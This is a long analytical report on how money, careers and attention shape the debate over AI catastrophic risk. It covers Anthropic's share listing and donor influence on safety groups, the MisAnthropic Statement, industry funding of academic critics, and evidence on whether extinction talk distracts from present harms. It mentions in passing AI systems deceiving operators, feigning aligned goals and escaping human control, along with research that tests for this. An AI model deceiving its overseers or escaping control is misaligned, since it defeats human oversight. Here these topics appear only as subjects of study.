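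Donors with such preferences could change the debate even if everyone in it freely says what they believe. If they fund groups that test models and write technical standards, but turn down groups that want to stop development, the groups they fund will grow faster. This amplification is the most plausible part of Bass's loop. As Anthropic's value rises, more money becomes available for the kinds of safety work its shareholders like.

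Anthropic's revised policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what happens if these donations become the main funding for the groups that oversee the company. Transformer reported that, as of March, CAIS, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

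Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that AI safety funding is concentrated in itself and Good Ventures, and has asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". Many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow them to accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

But if the new donors are Anthropic's staff, a group with many donors can still depend on Anthropic's share price. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* warns that a single dominant funder encourages a "party line" and is a single point of failure. Splitting Coefficient in two would still leave a single point of failure if both halves relied on Anthropic shares.

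Safety groups lost a major donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Nonprofits lost grants that FTX's foundation had promised, and some had to return money they had already received. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's shares would be less damaging in one respect, because nobody could reclaim donations from stock that employees had earned legitimately.

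### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, opponents from several camps published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They said the company used safety as a brand even though it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suited it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

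The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), although CAIS's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says it joined a "rare coalition". Constantin lists more detailed charges from CAIS, including that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

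About 90 people signed. They included Nate Soares of MIRI and the heads of the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, who think AI could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon also signed. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories included the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism.

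Such a broad alliance is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because its members reject Anthropic's position for incompatible reasons. Soares thinks the company is far too relaxed about extinction, while Verdon thinks such fears are exaggerated. Some signatories also had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, now runs another AI company. The chief executive of the Authors Guild also signed, and the guild represents writers who have fought Anthropic over copyright.

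The statement is more useful as a test of whether money keeps safety groups quiet. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a post by Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, who wrote that "numerous" safety groups had privately told CAIS they agreed with the statement but couldn't sign it without risking relationships or future funding. He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured "the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

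If he is right, groups with independent money should have been more willing to sign than groups that depend on donors with Anthropic shares. The list fits that prediction fairly well. The Future of Life Institute had Vitalik Buterin's gift, MIRI had reserves, and PauseAI US had no Coefficient grant to lose. Nobody from METR, Epoch AI or Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, appears on the list.

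Other explanations fit the list too. Coefficient may prefer to fund groups with moderate views, which wouldn't have signed anyway. A group that tests models may avoid campaigns so that both sides trust its results, and METR had a team working inside Anthropic at the time. The pattern also has exceptions. CAIS itself has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and three of its leaders signed.

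Hendrycks didn't name the groups or say how many there were, so nobody can check his account with them. He wanted signatures, and a group that disliked the wording may have found it easier to cite money worries than to argue with him. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. By "relationships" he could just as easily have meant friendships or access to models as money. Even if the groups were sincere, they may have overestimated the danger, since he doesn't report that any funder threatened them.

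Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a group that was afraid to sign would also be afraid to let Hendrycks name it. Hendrycks himself took a risk by accusing a company whose shareholders include CAIS's past funders. His report makes it likely that at least a few groups worried about money, but it doesn't show that funding explains most of the missing signatures. An anonymous survey of safety groups that also asked about their funding would be much better evidence.

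Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the statement directly. When the departing researcher Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint in September, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Hashim also quotes a New York Times essay reporting that Amodei had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Those staff include many of the people who will decide which safety groups receive Anthropic's money.

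### Grantees who have criticised Anthropic

Fear of losing money hasn't silenced everyone. The day after the statement appeared, Soares posted *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) under the username So8res. He argued that Anthropic doesn't act as its leaders' beliefs about the danger would require, and he called its public communications "slimy". MIRI's past donors include Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. But MIRI had already turned from technical research to public persuasion, so it had less reason than most groups to seek the approval of lab employees.

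METR is a better test because it needs Anthropic's cooperation and has indirectly received money from Coefficient. It still criticised Anthropic's August risk report, but the criticism was technical, and a funder can accept that more easily than a claim that the company shouldn't exist.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and disclosed the funding in the same article. It later published Hendrycks's claim that Anthropic had nearly captured its overseers.

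## Who pays for academic criticism of AI

Gebru has accused AI safety groups of depending on technology billionaires. Academic critics of AI mostly rely on university salaries, public grants and money from older American foundations, though AI companies have funded many of their colleagues.

Critics such as Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hanna is a sociologist who left Google and became research director at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that "artificial intelligence" is largely a marketing term, and that people who predict doom exaggerate the technology as much as the people who sell it do.

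Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptics who expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control. They would be wrong if AI took over most office work by 2028, but Bender and Hanna's objections to how companies treat workers and use other people's writing would still stand.

### Salaries and public grants

Bender is a tenured professor at the University of Washington, so her employer can't easily dismiss her for her opinions. Her salary would be the same whether she put the chance of catastrophe at zero or 50 per cent. Younger academics are less secure, because they need grants to pay students and win promotion.

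In the United States, many of those grants come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which spent about $1 billion on computing research in 2024, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). The NSF used to reward work on bias and ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, co-sponsored by Amazon. In April 2025 it began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation. The cancelled projects included one on reducing bias in medical information and others on spotting deepfakes, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Casey Fiesler, a professor in Colorado, lost an AI education grant that she had considered "totally safe", Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times.

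Congress later rejected most of the cuts the Trump administration wanted and gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, about 3 per cent less than the year before (*Automation Without Understanding* (2026)). But the cancellations had already affected what people study. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* reports that some researchers changed topic so they could keep publishing and supporting their students.

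These decisions give researchers who study bias a reason to describe their work differently or look for private funding, though they don't reward any particular view on extinction risk.

### The Grey Hoodie study

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how much company money reaches AI researchers. Its name comes from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists who would help fight limits on smoking.

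"The Grey Hoodie Project" listed 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. It counted professors as ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The last column of the table gives a range for the share of professors who had received company money. The low end assumes that none of the professors with unknown funding had received any, and the high end assumes that all of them had.

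| Professors | Company money | None | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

When the Abdallas also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial tie to the companies. Of the 17 commentaries on AI and society they examined in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with such a tie.

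Company money was common among the ethics researchers, 58 per cent of whom had received it, but the share was the same for AI professors in general, so the figure is not evidence that ethics researchers were especially dependent on it. Researchers needed only one ethics paper in five years to be included, so the group probably contains people who mostly work on something else. The study excludes linguists and sociologists, so it provides little evidence about critics like Bender and Hanna. It also gives no amounts, and counts a small award from decades ago the same as a new laboratory.

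The Abdallas acknowledge that four elite departments aren't typical. They don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed that he had interned at Google and that part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

### Newer studies of company money

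Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted funded papers rather than funded researchers. Companies funded about 10 per cent of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 per cent. This is compatible with the Abdallas' result, because a professor who once won a Google award can write dozens of papers without Google's money.

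The 10 per cent is a minimum, since it relies on what authors chose to acknowledge. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues checked 295 papers on social media in leading journals for authors with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. About 49 per cent of the papers had at least one such author, but only 20 per cent contained any sign of a tie. In AI policy, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a prominent paper calling for evidence-based policy had 17 authors, five of whom had business affiliations that it didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies.

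The social media study also looked at research topics, which the Abdallas hadn't done. Authors with company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. This is only a correlation, and it isn't about AI ethics, but it is what one would expect if companies preferred to fund research that blames users.

This kind of amplification can shift a field quite far. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 scholars look for technical fixes to biased software, 50 ask whether anyone should use it at all, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds 20 of the scholars looking for fixes, and each uses the money to publish three papers a year. The field now produces 90 papers a year on fixes and 50 on whether to use the software, so the share on fixes has risen from 50 to 64 per cent.

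AI companies' own research suggests that they accept discussion of extinction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, and left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to the universities. The Omidyar Network, which funds work on present harms, helped pay for the study. In December 2023, OpenAI also launched $10 million of grants, with support from Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, for outside research on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

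An academic who wants funding from an AI company doesn't have to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. She probably has a better chance of getting the money if she studies a future danger the company hopes to solve than if she studies harm its current products cause.

### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She, Bender and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper arguing that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and produce fluent language that readers mistake for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

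Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising its diversity efforts. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, apologised to staff and accepted "the responsibility of working to restore your trust" (SiliconANGLE, 2021), but didn't say Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell,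 Gebru's co-lead and another author of the paper, saying she had broken its rules on confidential files.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that Google fired Gebru after she refused to retract published work. This is a simplification, because the paper was published in March 2021, after she had left, and the two sides disagree about whether she resigned. Even on Google's account, she lost her job in a dispute that began with a paper criticising technology Google was selling. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research, which makes it harder to believe that the paper's quality was Google's only concern.

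Demis Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and went on running Google DeepMind. Google probably tolerated this largely because he was far more senior than Gebru had been and the statement didn't criticise any product.

### The foundations behind DAIR

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after she left Google. SiliconANGLE reported that it had $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Rockefeller's share seems to have been small, since the foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced a grant of nearly $200,000 the following March.

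DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) includes statements from the heads of the other four funders, who talk about racism, policing, housing and freedom from corporate constraints. Foundations with social-justice programmes reward work on such harms, and an applicant who thought extinction was a bigger problem would have trouble explaining why she wanted money to study hiring software. That gives her some reason to state a low probability of extinction or leave the subject out, but little reason to argue about the number.

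DAIR has no university behind it, so it depends on donors much as a safety nonprofit does. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) quotes Gebru's complaint that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy", and reports that DAIR planned to earn money from consulting to protect its independence. Her complaint fits some foundations better than others. Pierre Omidyar made his fortune at eBay, and Mozilla has long got most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, but the Ford Foundation's money originally came from cars.

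Older foundations usually spread their investments widely, so they have less to lose from a fall in AI shares than Good Ventures does. If a tenth of Ford's $16 billion endowment were in AI companies and those holdings lost half their value, the endowment would shrink by 5 per cent. A foundation with more than half its assets in Anthropic would lose over 25 per cent of its assets if the value of Anthropic's shares halved.

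### Humanity AI and the gap in funding

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Star's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with US$500mil* (2025) describes the coalition's aim as reducing developers' control over the technology.

Only part of that money goes through a shared fund. The foundations also count grants from their own budgets, such as the $10 million in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The shared fund made its first grants, worth $8 million, in May 2026. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say over AI. In September,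 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million, due by 21 October.

Although the coalition wants to limit tech companies' influence, one of its $500,000 grants went to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016. The human rights group Access Now left the partnership in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes.

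If the foundations keep their promise, Humanity AI will spend an average of $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports AI safety commitments of $352 million in August alone. Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 will be at least ten times Humanity AI's yearly average. The gap between individual groups is similar. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That is almost ten times what DAIR started with.

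Academic critics will get only a fraction of Humanity AI's money, because it also supports schools, artists and workers' groups, and its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes projects that consist only of research. But universities and governments pay many critics' salaries, which comparisons of donations leave out. The foundations could also afford to give more. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year, about $800 million for Ford, though Ford also funds many other causes.

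Money linked to AI companies is also reaching community groups. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in October (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That is half of what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. But some are local news organisations, and an editor who hopes for another grant has a reason to criticise the company less. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of DAIR's first backers, now has a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities use AI.

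### Whether anyone pays for denial

Neither DAIR's founding funders nor Humanity AI seems to have offered money for showing that AI won't cause a catastrophe. Security is one of Humanity AI's priorities, but the examples in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. MacArthur spent decades funding work on nuclear weapons, so these funders aren't hostile to the idea of catastrophe.

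Humanity AI's open call gives priority to projects that use open-weight or open-source models over closed ones, which puts it on one side of a question that matters to people who fear catastrophe. An applicant who worried about open-weight models, as safety advocates do, would have a reason not to say so.

The closest thing to paid denial of AI risk comes from outside this camp. In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, gave its annual "Luddite Award" to people warning of an AI apocalypse. The companies fund its work in general, so their donations don't show that they paid for that opinion. Most academic critics would reject the think tank's politics, since they want stricter rules for the same companies.

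A safety funder has paid directly for arguments that the risk is low. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, with prizes of up to $50,000. One winner, "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", argued that AI systems are very unlikely to pretend to share their makers' goals while secretly pursuing others.

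## Attention, careers and disciplinary loyalty among academic critics

Hardly anyone pays academic critics to say that AI won't cause a catastrophe. But many believe that they and the people they want to protect lose out when others warn of one. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender wrote that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography are the real threat from AI. They accused AI companies of using research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

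*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, argues that doomsday talk does harm in two ways. It leads countries to race to develop an all-powerful machine, which encourages investment in tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them, and it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Bender was still making a similar charge in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies say "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

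### How the claim creates a stake

If the critics are right, a scholar who studies biased hiring software loses part of her audience whenever a legislator or editor starts to worry about extinction. That gives her an incentive to say the risk of catastrophe is low, or to change the subject. Even if she privately puts the risk at 5 per cent, she may keep quiet because she thinks disclosing it would benefit AI companies. Her motive could be her career or concern for job applicants. The incentive depends on what she believes about attention, so it can exist even if the critics are wrong.

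Whether the claim is true depends on how much new attention extinction brings to AI. Say that a legislature would otherwise spend *T* hours on AI, that extinction takes up *x* hours, and that interest in extinction adds *gx* hours to the total. Present harms then get

*T* + *gx* − *x* = *T* + (*g* − 1)*x*.

If *T* is 20 hours and *x* is 5, present harms get 16 hours when *g* is 0.2 and 23 hours when *g* is 1.6. Critics lose attention if *g* is below 1 and gain it if *g* is above 1.

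In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) test each premise of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they find most of the premises unsupported. Critics say, for example, that fear of extinction increases hype and investment, but a simpler explanation, they argue, is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did attract investment, more investment wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from those harms, but executives can do that without mentioning extinction.

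### What happened when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

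Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

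In the second study, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The drop did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

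Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted this result for the sake of people who fear extinction. A post from the alarmed side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, complains that she referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about discrimination or job losses. But they measured opinions right after a single exposure to headlines, and participants could rate both risks highly without having to choose between them, as a legislator with limited time must. Hoes made a similarly limited claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves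 open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Legislators' time, grants and newsroom space

Three sets of documents give a rough idea of how much institutional attention extinction gets. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers reports by 18 US state committees on AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorts 210 state bills that could affect private companies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that mentioned a negative effect of AI.

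| Documents | Catastrophe or frontier models | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| State committee reports (Migineishvili and colleagues) | None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content |
| State bills, 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | 2.9% on frontier or foundation models, 5.4% on AI safety | 11.7% on high-risk automated decisions, 9.6% on employment, 8.8% on health |
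| News articles, 2022 to 2024 (Allaham and colleagues) | 7% mentioned existential risks | 51% mentioned societal risks, 33% legal risks and rights |

Extinction takes up so little of these documents that it can't have displaced much else in them. But the figures don't show which stories made the front page, and the news figures are approximate because the language model that sorted the articles often classified them differently from human coders.

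Total attention to AI risk has also grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. Even if half of the 2025 AI-risk articles had been about extinction, the other half's share of output would have been 12 times the 2016 share for all AI-risk articles. Much of that growth probably came from ChatGPT and the stock market, so it doesn't show that *g* is above 1.

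Critics have lost some important battles over legislation. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, including big cuts to Colorado's 2024 law. Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. Gluck and colleagues attribute the opposition to broad AI laws mainly to industry and free-market advocates, and Brennen thinks the federal campaign against state laws may have influenced what states passed. States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026. Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, and the only new law on frontier models that Brennen found was Connecticut's narrow protection for whistleblowers.

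Nature's second reason, that executives dominate the conversation, has more support. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. New Jersey's AI committee heard from 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. But executives can evidently dominate a discussion without talk of extinction. Leach blames the industry's stories about progress and about which rules are feasible, and New Jersey's report was one of the 18 that said nothing about AI pursuing its own goals.

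The best evidence for the critics comes from Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new priorities included cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so the government chose to focus on some AI harms over others, though the choice was not exactly between bias and extinction.

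The critics have not obviously lost grant funding in absolute terms, since the Ford Foundation gave DAIR another $1.1 million three months after the 2023 extinction statement. But safety funding has grown much faster.

In Congress the two kinds of concern now often appear together. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April discussion that covered pornographic deepfakes and government data as well as fears of "destruction". Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) reports that in August members cited both the dangers of advanced models and the loss of millions of jobs in one letter demanding hearings. But IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* suggests that dangerous capabilities are increasingly driving the agenda, so the distraction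 claim could become truer than it was when most of these studies collected their data.

Some safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of extinction hasn't mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

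### What journals and hiring committees reward

A paper on biased software can report something that has already happened. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Other researchers could repeat the test, and the companies could fix the programs.

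Nobody can collect data on human extinction, so a sociologist who writes about it will struggle to satisfy reviewers at journals that expect interviews, documents or statistics, even if the reviewers share her fears. Philosophers have less trouble because their journals publish arguments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), for example, challenges the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It cites policymakers' interest in extinction as a reason to examine that argument closely. A philosopher can therefore build a career on doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe, but the work matters less if nobody else expects one.

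Computer scientists can study AI risk through experiments on existing models, such as testing whether a model deceives its operators. Reviewers can check the results, but concluding from them that AI could cause extinction takes several more steps of argument.

Hiring and promotion committees usually look at publications in respected venues, citations, grants and letters from senior people in the field. An assistant professor of sociology who spends three years studying whether AI could cause human extinction may publish fewer papers than a colleague who studies hiring software, and the senior sociologists who write her letters may not know how to judge them. She would have much less trouble in machine learning. These career pressures affect what she studies more than what she believes, since she can put the risk of extinction at 20 per cent and still write about hiring software. Nobody seems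 to have compared the careers of similar academics who did and didn't work on extinction, so the size of the effect is a guess.

### How a field defends its authority

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' efforts to separate real science from everything else. These efforts often help scientists keep their authority and funding. Hanna and Bender do some boundary-work in Scientific American when they urge policymakers to listen to "scholars and activists who practice peer review" and call much company research "junk science".

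Hanna and Bender's complaint has merit. OpenAI had said that its systems could solve problems that weren't in their training data, and outsiders couldn't check this because the company wouldn't describe the data. But the standard Hanna and Bender propose also favours people like themselves, and it distinguishes the two sides less well now that safety researchers have published thousands of peer-reviewed papers.

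*Big bang, low bar*, a journal article replying to Nature, quotes critics who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". The principle in its title, which would favour the other side, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. By that standard, a lack of data isn't a good reason to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

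Academics also compete with AI companies for authority. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for research on safety and reliability than any of the six universities they studied. Officials who think the main problem is controlling advanced models will probably consult the companies first, while those who think it is discrimination or working conditions have more reason to consult academics. University researchers therefore have a stake in how officials define the problem, regardless of how likely extinction is.

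### How separate the two fields are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and 609 used terms from both.

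They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within a field, significantly more than when they shuffled the labels or the links. Only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics author pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent with random labels.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few authors connect the fields, but most of this concentration comes from the general shape of co-authorship networks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and the figure was still 86.4 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. By their own classification, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so the divide is not complete.

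Co-authorship is weak evidence of what researchers think about extinction, because much safety research deals with ordinary reliability and specialists in any two subjects tend to work with their own kind. But the separation helps explain disciplinary loyalty. A researcher's co-authors and reviewers come mostly from the same field, and safety researchers attack a model to make it fail, while ethics researchers audit it for bias in its social setting. Roytburg and Miller think that researchers who cross between the fields face serious social and professional disadvantages. An ethics researcher who began to warn about extinction would risk losing the goodwill of people whose support she needs, as would a safety researcher who dismissed the danger.

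### The market for books and commentary

A scholar with a strong view of AI can also sell books about it to the public. HarperCollins published Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con: How to Fight Big Tech's Hype and Create the Future We Want* (2025) in the United States, and an imprint of Penguin Random House published it in Britain. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. They later renamed their newsletter after their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and began to expand the essay into another book.

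Royalties are probably not the main reason academic critics write books. If a $30 book sells 30,000 copies and pays its authors 10 per cent, two authors get $45,000 each before tax and their agent's fee. That is less than a professor typically earns in a year, and most academic authors sell far fewer copies. Invitations to speak, calls from journalists and a larger audience for the next book may be worth more. Universities value the attention too, and Bender's university advertised her BBC interview on the Tech Policy Lab website.

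Authors who warn of extinction get the same rewards. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and so was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *TIME*'s first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, published in 2023, included Bender, Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 bestseller.

The made-up curve for executives earlier in this report peaked in the middle. The curve for authors probably dips there, because a book that puts the risk at between 2 and 15 per cent is hard to sell. This rewards both low and high estimates, so it may make public statements more extreme in both directions without favouring either side. Publishers can produce the same effect by choosing authors who already hold firm views. "AI as Normal Technology" is a partial exception, since it predicts that AI will bring large but slow changes.

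Each side's success also gives the other something to write about. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the claims of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, and depends on them for its subject.

### Rewards for taking catastrophe seriously

In 2015, most of the profession agreed with academics who dismissed the risk of extinction, but that is no longer so. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 professors of AI signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, and argues that people can take both catastrophe and present harms seriously. Governments have since set up institutes that hire researchers to test for dangerous capabilities, and safety funders offer far larger grants than the foundations behind DAIR. For a young computer scientist, the financial incentive now probably favours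 concern about catastrophe.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, became much more worried about AI in 2023, and journalists have sought them out ever since. Bengio went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, which dozens of governments support. Both men were already famous, so they had little need for the attention. Douglas Hofstadter, who had doubted for decades that machines were anywhere near human thought, said the same year that recent progress terrified him. He had to admit he had been wrong, and he had no new institute or company to promote.

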